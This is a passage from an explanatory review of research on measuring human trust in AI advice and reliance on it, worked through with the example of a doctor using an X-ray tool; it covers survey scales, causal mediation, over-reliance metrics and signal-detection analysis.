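Visser and colleagues describe a theory in which trust comes from expecting benefit and distrust from expecting harm, so a person can have both or neither. For example, a doctor who has found the X-ray tool excellent on adults and dangerous on children may both trust and distrust it, while a doctor who has never used it may do neither. Both doctors can get the same combined score. The score is 3.5 if the new user answers 1 to all twelve items, or if the experienced doctor answers 4 to every trust item and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6 to the distrust items.

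The two dimensions could still be an artefact of wording. People sometimes misread negative statements or answer them differently from positive ones, which can make the negative items group together whatever they mean. This has happened in usability questionnaires, and both McGrath's and Scharowski's teams concede that it could explain their results. Scharowski and colleagues reply that separating trust from distrust has a basis in theory, and that the two scores differ in how strongly they are related to people's emotions, not just in the direction of the relationship. The second point is only partly convincing, because people who react strongly to negative statements about an AI may also react strongly to negative words about their own mood.

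Other surveys find the same split between trust and distrust, but their evidence is inconclusive. In Kopka's study, a two-variable model fit better than a one-variable model, but the trust and distrust scores still correlated at −0.79. In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, a survey of 923 people, two distrust items formed a separate group, one that AI can intentionally do bad things and the other that it can intentionally give wrong advice. But these items share most of their wording, and they may measure whether people think AI has intentions at all.

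A better test would vary meaning and wording independently. It could include negative statements about benefit ("the tool will not help me") and positive ones about harm ("my patients are safe with this tool"). If answers grouped by benefit and harm rather than by positive and negative wording, the case for two dimensions would be much stronger. Until someone runs this test, reporting two scores is safer, because readers can't recover them from a published average.

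### Whether asking about trust changes reliance

A questionnaire might change the behaviour that researchers want to study. Someone who has just rated their trust in an AI may start to wonder about its mistakes and check its answers more carefully. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect.

*Questioning trust in AI research* (Schrills, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 149 people made decisions about patterns in abstract figures with advice from an AI. Some participants answered questions about trust before the first block of the task and others before the second. Within each group, some got a longer questionnaire than others. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the AI and how long they took.

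The researchers found no effect of the questions on behaviour. Participants' agreement with the AI matched the reliability they were told to expect, and correlated only weakly with their stated trust.

This suggests that asking people about trust before they use a system does not distort what they do next. Asking beforehand would avoid the problem in Küper's study, where the ratings came after the decisions. But people who have not yet used a system can only report an expectation based on what they have heard. Researchers have to ask again afterwards to find out what people learn from using it.

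The experiment could also have missed a small effect. A comparison between two groups of about 75 people has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of just under half a standard deviation, and will often miss smaller ones. The experiment also used only a single round of questions, so its result may not apply when people rate their trust after each of fifty decisions. Researchers who plan to ask that often could skip the questions for a randomly chosen group and compare its behaviour with everyone else's.

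### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems after people have used them | The Jian scale, with separate scores for trust and distrust | Long, and some items suit AI advice poorly |
| Following trust through a session | McGrath and colleagues' three statements, at intervals | No items on distrust or honesty |
| Judging one piece of health advice | Kopka and colleagues' ten items, or their four-item short form | Tested only on advice about symptoms |
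| Rating each of many decisions | One question, with the same wording throughout | Consistency unknown, and hard to compare across studies |
| Accounting for prior attitudes | A scale of general trust in machines, before first use | May be unrelated to trust in a system that performs badly |

None of these measures can show whether trust is warranted. The doctor who admired the X-ray tool's interface and the one who checked its answers may both score 5.2, because they are rating their trust and not its cause. Asking for their reasons would help only if they knew what had influenced them. Distinguishing the two doctors would require a test like Jacovi and Miller's, which changes the tool itself.

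Researchers can't tell from a trust score alone whether someone trusts a system too much, because trust scores and reliability have no common unit. For example, they can't say whether 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust in a tool that is right 90 percent of the time. They can instead ask people to estimate the tool's accuracy as a percentage and compare the estimate with the true figure, although this measures only one part of people's attitude toward the tool, their belief about its accuracy.

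## Does trust cause reliance?

The arrow from trust to reliance in the causal diagram means that changing only a doctor's trust in the X-ray tool would change how often the doctor follows it. A confounder such as experience could make trusting doctors follow the tool more often, so that correlation alone doesn't show that trust causes reliance. Researchers have built several models of how trust turns into behaviour, but a model can predict behaviour well even if trust has no effect on it.

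### Trust compared with self-confidence

One of the oldest models comes from John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and the 1994 paper of the same title that he published with Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

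On this account, reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence. Suppose a consultant and a trainee both rate their trust in the X-ray tool at 6 out of 10, but the consultant's self-confidence is 8 and the trainee's is 3. The differences are −2 and +3, so the consultant will tend to decide alone and the trainee will tend to follow the tool. Their trust ratings alone could not predict this, because they are the same.

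*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments. In the first, people managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the work harder changed neither their use of the automation nor their self-confidence, so the experiment could not show whether difficulty affects automation use through self-confidence. In the third experiment, where people had to detect hostile ships, perceived workload also influenced automation use. Patton varied task difficulty but only measured trust and self-confidence, so these results don't show that either one causes reliance.

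Self-confidence can also change during a task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more self-confidence over the task than those who received none. Participants who relied more on the advice also gained more confidence in both themselves and the AI. When both kinds of confidence rise together, the difference between them can stay the same, so researchers who measure that difference only after the advice may miss its connection with reliance.

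### The cost of checking

A doctor with an AI tool has three options, one more than Lee and Moray's operators had. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) lists them as solving the task alone, accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and using the answer but verifying it, which takes extra effort. In this model, people's beliefs about the AI determine which option they choose, and the results then change those beliefs.

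A doctor can decide whether to check an AI tool's answer by weighing the time a check takes against the harm of missing an error. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and always reveals an error, and the doctor considers a missed error as bad as losing 60 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 3/60, or 5 percent. A doctor who thinks the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time should check, and one who thinks it is wrong 3 percent of the time should not. Trust matters here as a belief about the error rate, but its effect depends on the stakes, which set the threshold. Believing the error rate is 1 percent instead of 3 percent makes no difference in this example, because both are below 5 percent.

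In practice, checking is rarely all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long people check, and predicts that the time falls linearly with the logarithm of the AI's error rate. Suppose each minute of checking catches half of the remaining errors, and a doctor stops when the remaining risk is 2 percent because the errors another minute would catch aren't worth the time. The doctor then checks for three minutes if the tool is wrong 16 percent of the time (16 to 8 to 4 to 2), two minutes if it is wrong 8 percent of the time, and one minute if it is wrong 4 percent of the time.

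Surprisingly, a better tool saves time without reducing the number of errors that get through, because in all three cases the doctor stops checking once the remaining risk is 2 percent. Patients see fewer mistakes only when the tool's own error rate falls below 2 percent and the doctor stops checking altogether. Too much trust lets more errors through. If the tool is wrong 16 percent of the time but the doctor believes the figure is 4 percent, the doctor checks for one minute and leaves an 8 percent risk. *Counting the Bandages* also predicts that inducing over-trust generally makes work faster and worse.

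This account gives trust a clear causal role. An experimenter could test it by telling people different error rates and measuring how long they spend checking. So far, *Counting the Bandages* has tested the predictions about checking time and over-trust only on AI reviewers, which may not behave like people.

### Trust as a hidden state

A person might also follow advice out of a general feeling about the system, without calculating anything. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, modeled this process using the decisions of 245 online workers. Each worker judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with predictions from an AI that was correct for 15 of them. Workers learned the correct answer after every decision. They gained 10 points for a right decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending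 on their randomly assigned group.

Their model is a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a worker is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe, and that the next state depends on the present one but not on earlier ones. It has three parts:

- The chance of starting in each state, given the worker's background and the first case.
- The chance of moving from one state to another, given the new case and what happened last time (whether the worker accepted the advice and whether it was right).
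- The chance of accepting the advice, given the worker's state, the case and what happened last time.

As an invented example, suppose workers accept advice 40 percent of the time in the low state, 65 percent in the medium state and 90 percent in the high state. After the AI makes a mistake, a worker in the medium state has a 30 percent chance of dropping to low, 60 percent of staying and 10 percent of rising to high. This worker's chance of accepting the next piece of advice falls from 65 percent to 0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 65 + 0.1 × 90, or 60 percent.

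Li and colleagues tried versions with two to six states and chose the one with three, which gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. To test the model, they fitted it to the decisions of four fifths of the workers and predicted those of the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every worker's decisions. It predicted individual decisions better than three general-purpose statistical methods, an older model with a fixed formula for changes in trust, and a model in which workers weigh benefits and drawbacks.

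The last comparison is less damaging to cost-benefit accounts than it seems. Li and colleagues used a version in which the worker estimates the AI's accuracy from its recent record. Rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite answer, so a worker who thinks the AI is right 75 percent of the time should expect to be right only 25 percent of the time after rejecting its advice. This version leaves out the details of the case, anything the worker knows about incomes, and the effort of thinking about the case. A model that included them might do much better.

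In the fitted model, workers facing the larger penalty were slightly less likely to change state. A worker in the high state who had just accepted advice was about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. Predictions got worse when the researchers removed the last outcome's influence on either the state or the decision itself, which suggests that experience affects reliance both through the hidden state and in other ways.

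But the hidden state may not be trust. Li and colleagues never asked workers how much they trusted the AI. They labelled the states low, medium and high according to how often workers in each state accepted advice, so the high state was bound to predict more acceptance. The high state could equally represent low self-confidence or a wish to finish quickly. Workers in the low state who accepted advice were also about 19 percentage points more likely to stay in that state when the advice turned out to be right than when it was wrong. If the state were low trust, good advice should have made them more likely to leave it.

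### Trust defined as checking less

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as behaviour rather than a hidden state. A user who trusts a system checks it less often. Their model concerns the relationship between users and AI developers, not single pieces of advice. Developers choose whether to make safe systems, which cost more, or unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. Users choose to use the system every time, never use it, or decide based on what they find when they check.

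Comparing two of the users' strategies shows how much a user can gain from trust. A "tit-for-tat" user checks in every round and stops using the system if it was unsafe. A trusting user does the same until the developer has behaved well three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, the first user makes 10 checks and the second makes 4.75 on average. If a safe system is worth 4 per round and each check subtracts 0.5, the first user gains 3.50 per round and the second about 3.76. Someone who never checks gains 4 but has no protection if the developer is unsafe.

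Bashir and colleagues model successful strategies spreading among both users and developers. In the long run, users either avoid unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems or widely adopt safe ones. They widely adopt safe systems when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough to do occasionally. In one simulation where checking was burdensome, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage by making unsafe systems, and users then abandoned them.

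This model cannot show that trust causes people to check less, because it treats trust and checking less as the same thing. It does add an arrow that the causal diagram lacks, from users' behaviour back to reliability. If no doctor ever checks the X-ray tool, its vendor has less reason to keep it accurate.

### Testing the arrow with mediation analysis

Researchers who want to test whether trust carries an effect usually change some feature of a system, measure trust, and record what people do. Suppose they add an explanation to the X-ray tool's advice for a random half of doctors. They then estimate two equations:

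trust = constant + a × explanation + error

reliance = constant + c′ × explanation + b × trust + error

Here a is the effect of the explanation on trust, b is the change in reliance that goes with one more point of trust, and c′ is the direct effect, which does not pass through trust. The indirect effect is a × b, and so

total effect = c′ + a × b.

If the explanation raises trust by half a point, each point of trust adds 8 percentage points to the rate of following advice, and the direct effect is 2 points, then the total effect is 2 + 0.5 × 8, or 6 percentage points. (The formula assumes that trust has the same effect with and without the explanation.)

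A structural equation model estimates several equations of this kind together. It can also treat trust as an unobserved variable that influences the answers to several questions. Researchers report how closely such a model reproduces the correlations in their data, but a close fit does not prove that the model has the direction of causation right, because a model in which reliance causes trust can often fit just as well.

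The hardest assumption to justify is that trust and reliance have no unmeasured common cause. Randomly assigning the explanation protects the estimates of a (the explanation's effect on trust) and of the total effect from confounding, but the doctors' level of trust was not randomly assigned. The estimate of b (trust's effect on reliance) therefore comes from comparing doctors who trusted the tool with doctors who did not, and these groups may differ in many other ways.

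An example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose there are 400 users, half experts and half novices. Experts follow the AI's advice 30 percent of the time and novices 70 percent of the time, regardless of how much they trust it. Only 25 percent of the experts report high trust, compared with 75 percent of the novices.

| Users | High trust | Follow advice | Low trust | Follow advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
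| 200 experts | 50 | 15 (30%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| 200 novices | 150 | 105 (70%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| All 400 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |

High-trust users could follow advice 60 percent of the time and low-trust users 40 percent even if trust had no effect on anyone. This could happen if most of the high-trust users were novices, and novices followed advice more often than experts regardless of trust.

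Randomising a feature of the system does not solve the problem. Suppose researchers show a quality badge to a random half of such users, and it raises the share with high trust by 20 percentage points among both experts and novices. Trust doesn't affect whether these users follow advice, so the badge doesn't change how often they follow it. The two equations nevertheless give an indirect effect of about +4 percentage points and a direct effect of about −4. These add up to the correct total of zero, but each effect should itself be zero. The direct effect comes out negative because the badge has moved some experts into the high-trust group. Among people with equal trust, those who saw the badge are therefore more likely to be experts, who follow advice less.

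If the researchers record expertise and compare experts only with experts, both false effects disappear. They would have to do the same for every other common cause, such as self-confidence, workload or the difficulty of the case. Patton cites three earlier studies in which trust statistically mediated between automation's reliability and people's dependence on it. The same assumption, that no common cause has been left out, applies to them.

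Trust can also predict reliance without explaining why a particular design changes it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes withheld its advice. People who had more confidence in the AI accepted more of its recommendations. But the researchers found too little evidence that withholding advice changed experts' confidence more than other people's, so they could not attribute the design's different effect on experts to confidence.

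### What three recent studies can establish

Three studies from 2026 measured trust along with reliance or something close to it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) followed people through a series of decisions with AI advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) asked people to judge financial advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) had people discuss a public budget with an AI assistant.

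| Study | What the researchers randomised | What they only measured | When they asked about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Which series of problems each person received | Trust, and switches to the AI's answer | After each problem, before the next |
| Kapadia and colleagues | The style of the advice and the label naming its source | Trust, intended reliance and other ratings | Together with intended reliance |
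| Yazan and colleagues | The assistant's warmth and personalisation | Trust and the final decision | After the final decision |

In the preliminary study in *Adjust for Trust*, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before the next problem.

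Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's by the person's trust rating from the previous problem. They calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer in each group. The correlation between trust and this switching rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the task and the AI. Each rating came before the switch, so that switch could not have caused the rating.

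These correlations make the link look stronger than it is for individual decisions, because averaging within groups removes most of the variation that trust does not explain. In the example of experts and novices, the correlation between each person's trust and whether they follow advice is only 0.2. If we first average within the high-trust and low-trust groups, only two points remain (60 and 40 percent following advice). Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation becomes 1.

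The researchers also pooled cases from different doctors, so lasting differences between the doctors could explain why they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. Suppose credulous doctors accept 32 percent of wrong diagnoses and careful doctors accept 2 percent, whatever their current trust. If the credulous doctors supplied 80 percent of the high-trust cases and 20 percent of the others, the overall rates would be exactly 26 and 8 percent. With only 20 doctors, an imbalance like this is quite possible. Comparing each doctor's high-trust cases with the same doctor's low-trust cases would rule out this explanation, although a recent mistake by the AI could still affect both trust and the next decision.

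Srinivasan and Thomason then tested explanations and pauses that appeared only when trust was low or high. They randomised the help people received, but again did not randomise trust.

**Financial advice.** Kapadia and colleagues had 285 U.S. adults each rate advice on four financial problems. They wrote the same recommendation in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online community, and labelled its source correctly, incorrectly or not at all. They used a series of regressions rather than a structural equation model, and added people's ratings of the advice step by step.

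Trust was the strongest predictor of intended reliance. When trust was one standard deviation higher, intended reliance was 0.594 standard deviations higher, with the other ratings held constant. Advice style, label, decision type and people's familiarity with the situation together explained 14.8 percent of the variation in intended reliance, and adding trust and the other ratings raised this to 82.9 percent. Differences between advice styles also shrank greatly once the regressions included the ratings, which is consistent with style affecting intended reliance through the ratings.

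But people gave all these ratings together, and two of the questions were nearly the same: whether they would trust the advice in the situation described, and whether they would feel comfortable following it. Someone with a good general impression of the advice could give high answers to both. Kapadia and colleagues checked that the pattern was not just due to some people rating everything highly, but a good impression of one particular piece of advice could still explain it. They describe the results as associations and do not claim to have shown causal mediation. Nobody in the study had to act on the advice, so it provides no direct evidence about reliance as behaviour.

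In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and decided whether to approve experts' recommendation to set money aside for risks. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, always with the same arguments. The researchers randomly varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral and whether it related its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Participants then decided again before rating their trust in the assistant's competence and their emotional trust in it.

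In all four versions, more than half of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. The structural equation model gives these effects of warmth on an assistant that did not personalise its answers, in standardised units:

| Outcome | Direct effect | Indirect effect through trust | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidence in the experts | −0.150 | −0.007 | −0.157 |
| Switching away from the experts' advice | −0.042 | −0.012 | −0.054 |

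Warmth made the assistant less persuasive, but almost none of this effect went through trust, and the results for personalisation were similar. Neither feature detectably changed trust (a was close to zero), so the effect through trust, a × b, would be close to zero however strongly trust affected decisions (b). We therefore can't conclude from these results that trust doesn't affect reliance.

Separately, on b, people who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to side with it (0.209, p = 0.04). Since they rated their trust after deciding, some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot establish trust as the mechanism.

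In their data, knowledge of AI is also a likely common cause of trust and reliance. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more. Unlike expertise in the earlier example, knowledge of AI would make the link between trust and reliance look weaker than it is if the analysis ignored it. The researchers could adjust for it because they had measured it, but an unmeasured common cause could bias b in either direction.

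A better test would use a feature that does change trust and measure trust before the final decision. It would also measure users' self-confidence and expertise beforehand. Researchers could then raise trust in several unrelated ways, such as a good reputation, a run of correct answers or a friendly manner. If reliance rose by about the same amount per point of trust with each method, the effect would be harder to attribute to anything but trust.

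## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can count it directly. Judging whether it was appropriate is harder, because a doctor who followed wrong advice may have had no way to tell that it was wrong. Researchers handle this problem differently, and the same doctor's reliance can be classed as appropriate under one measure and inappropriate under another.

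Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 patients has a collapsed lung, then sees the X-ray tool's yes-or-no answer and can change the decision. The doctor never changes a decision that matches the tool's answer.

| First answers | Cases | Doctor switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
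| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 78 |

The doctor alone would have been right about 60 patients, and the tool alone about 80. With the tool's advice, the doctor is right about 78. A doctor with perfect discrimination, who always knew which of two conflicting answers was right, would have been right about 90. The limit is 90 because the doctor and the tool would both be wrong about the other 10.

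### How much the doctor relies

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 90 percent, since 60 answers matched from the start and 30 more matched after a switch. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Here it is 30 of 40, or 75 percent. A high agreement rate can be misleading, because a doctor who ignored this tool would still agree with it 60 percent of the time.

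For numerical judgements, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who estimates a patient's risk at 20 percent, sees the tool's estimate of 60 percent and settles on 30 percent has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the tool's estimate, a weight of 0.25. (Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in their review of measures, which would give 4.) With yes-or-no answers, a person who disagrees with the tool either switches to its answer or doesn't, so the average weight over the disagreements equals the switch rate.

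None of these measures distinguishes good switches from bad ones. A doctor who switched to the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right, and in all 10 where only the doctor was right, would have the same agreement and switch rates but would be right about only 70 patients. Final accuracy does not show whether a doctor rejected any bad advice. A doctor who accepted 28 of the 30 pieces of good advice and all 10 pieces of bad advice would also be right about 78 patients.

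### Three ways to count over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the measures of appropriate reliance into three views. In what they call the traditional view, the over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person also ends up giving. The tool was wrong about 20 patients, and the doctor ended up giving the same wrong answer for 16 of them, a rate of 80 percent. The under-reliance rate is the share of the AI's right answers that the person ends up rejecting. The doctor rejected 6 of the tool's 80 right answers, a rate of 7.5 percent.

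In 10 of the 16 cases, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so these figures don't by themselves show that the doctor accepts almost anything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that it makes a major difference, especially ethically, whether AI advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway. They therefore leave out every case where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest.

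Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched:

RAIR = 24 / 30 = 0.80

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their answer:

RSR = 4 / 10 = 0.40

A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this in practice, because some AI errors are random and leave no sign that a person could detect.

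Either rate can mislead on its own. Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores all advice has the reverse. The dermatologists in Küper's study had a RAIR of 0.10 and an RSR of 0.86. They rarely took any advice, so the high RSR doesn't necessarily mean they were good at spotting bad advice.

Cabitza and colleagues proposed the third view, the dominance view, in 2023. They ask how strongly the technology influenced the final decision and whether it helped or harmed. Their scheme names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, including the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. The table applies the three sets of names, as Raees and Papangelis give them, to the 100 patients.

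| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
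| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

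The same word can mean opposite things in different columns. When the doctor replaces a wrong answer with the tool's correct one, this is beneficial over-reliance under the dominance view but a success under the other two.

The dominance view also measures influence with odds ratios instead of proportions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes. For example, this doctor's odds of switching are 24 to 6, or 4, when the advice is right and 6 to 4, or 1.5, when it is wrong. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the quality of the advice made no difference to the doctor's odds of switching.

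### How little researchers agree

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found 22. Ten took the traditional view, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two took the dominance view. Thirteen reported an over-reliance rate and ten reported RAIR, but the review lists only two that reported both. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a tool that lowered over-reliance in one experiment did better than a tool that raised RAIR in another.

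Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. The over-reliance formula in the review's appendix divides the number of right answers that the person abandoned by the total number of disagreements. For the 100 patients, this is 6 of 40.

| Way of counting | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all wrong or all right advice | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| The reverse of RSR and RAIR | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
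| Share of all disagreements | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

The doctor's behaviour is the same in every row, but the ratio of over-reliance to under-reliance is more than ten to one by the first method, three to one by the second and one to one by the third.

The experiments also provide little evidence about professionals. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly paid online workers, and about half listed this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, so the measures remain largely untested on systems that write free text, whose answers can be only partly right.

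### Sensitivity and criterion

RAIR and RSR each depend on two things: how well a person tells good advice from bad, and how willing they are to take advice at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between people and AI systems. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the person follows, which is the same as RAIR. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the person follows, or 1 − RSR. From these come two numbers:

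sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.25 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. A sensitivity of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive one means they lean towards rejecting it. The doctor with the X-ray tool has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 60 percent, which gives a sensitivity of 0.59 and a criterion of −0.55. This means the doctor only weakly distinguishes right advice from wrong and leans towards accepting advice.

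People in experiments tend instead to reject AI advice that differs from their own answer. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When someone's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. Participants were not much worse than the doctor at telling good advice from bad, but were far less willing to accept advice overall.

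In about 21 of every 100 cases, only the AI was right, and in about 13, only the person was. People mostly kept their first answers and ended up right in about 17 or 18 of these 34 cases. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 21.

Which weakness matters more depends on the task. In one of the datasets, people judged hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better just by following it more often. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI. Their criterion was already close to neutral, so only better discrimination could have helped much.

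Sensitivity can be negative. When the AI contradicted them, the dermatologists in Küper's study followed 14 percent of its wrong advice and 10 percent of its right advice, a sensitivity of about −0.2. But the AI was wrong about only five of the 24 lesions, so this result may be due more to those five images than to how dermatologists generally respond to advice.

Every measure of this kind is less reliable when there are few cases. The doctor's RSR of 0.40 comes from ten patients, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. If the doctor had rejected all ten pieces of wrong advice, the false-alarm rate would be 0 and the formula would give infinite sensitivity. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 of 10 into 0.5 of 11. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because a very accurate system makes few errors for researchers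 to study.

### Where the criterion should be

Leaning towards acceptance is not a fault in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI output as a search for errors and gives a rule for where to draw the line. A person should override an answer only if what they see is at least β times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right, where

β = (chance it is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of overriding a right answer / cost of accepting a wrong one).

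Over-reliance is then a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and excessive suspicion is one that is too strict.

In 40 disagreements between the doctor and the X-ray tool, the tool is right 30 times and wrong 10 times. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as overriding a right one, β is 3, so the doctor needs fairly strong evidence to override the tool. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad, β falls to 1.5, and weaker evidence is enough.

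If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this doctor should have followed the tool more often, even though an RSR of 0.40 seemed to show a doctor who was too easily persuaded. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone with a sensitivity of 0.59 would do best by following the tool in about 97 percent of these disagreements. They would then be right about 80 patients, barely more than the tool alone.

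### Comparing the doctor with a rational agent

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an imaginary rational agent that has the same information: the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The agent knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and it picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. If all mistakes are equally bad, this is the answer more likely to be right. The agent's score is the benchmark, the most that anyone could expect to achieve with that information.

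The benchmark for the 100 patients depends on what the doctor could see. Suppose 20 of the 40 disagreements involve ordinary-looking X-rays, where the tool is right 18 times, and 20 involve unusual ones, where it is right 12 times. Suppose also that nothing else distinguishes the good advice from the bad.

The rational agent always follows the tool, because the tool is right 90 percent of the time on the ordinary images and 60 percent of the time on the unusual ones, where the doctor is right only 40 percent of the time. The agent therefore gets 50 + 18 + 12 = 80 patients right. The rule for β gives the same result. Unusual images make up 8 of the 10 cases of wrong advice and 12 of the 30 cases of right advice, so they are twice as likely when the tool is wrong, which is below the β of 3.

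Guo and colleagues then ask how well the agent would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The doctor followed the tool in 30 of the 40 disagreements. An agent with that restriction would follow it on all 20 ordinary images and on 10 of the unusual ones, which all look equally risky. It should expect the following results:

- 50 right answers where the doctor and the tool agree
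- 18 from following the tool on ordinary images
- 6 from following it on 10 unusual images
- 4 from rejecting it on the other 10

The restricted agent's total is 78, the same as the doctor's. Comparing the scores splits the doctor's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is the gap between the free agent and the restricted agent, 80 − 78, so the doctor loses 2 points by following the AI too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted agent and the doctor, 78 − 78, so the doctor loses nothing by following the AI in the wrong cases. No one with this information could have gained the other 10 points, between 80 and the 90 that perfect discrimination would score.

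The doctor's RSR of 0.40 looked bad, but the restricted agent's would be the same. The doctor could have raised it by rejecting more advice on unusual images, but each extra rejection would have had a 60 percent chance of being wrong.

The doctor's rate of following the tool was also perfectly calibrated, since the tool was right in 75 percent of the disagreements and the doctor followed it in 75 percent. This calibration caused the 2-point loss, just as it lowered accuracy in the earlier example of the colleague who accepted 80 answers picked at random.

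A different doctor who followed the tool in 30 randomly chosen disagreements would be right about 75 patients on average. This doctor would lose the same 2 points by following the tool too rarely, and 3 more by poor discrimination between its correct and incorrect advice.

### The same behaviour with better information

The split depends on what the doctor could have noticed. Suppose instead that 30 of the disagreements involve ordinary images, where the tool is right 27 times, and 10 involve unusual ones, where it is right 3 times. The totals, the doctor's answers, the RAIR of 0.80 and the RSR of 0.40 are all the same as before.

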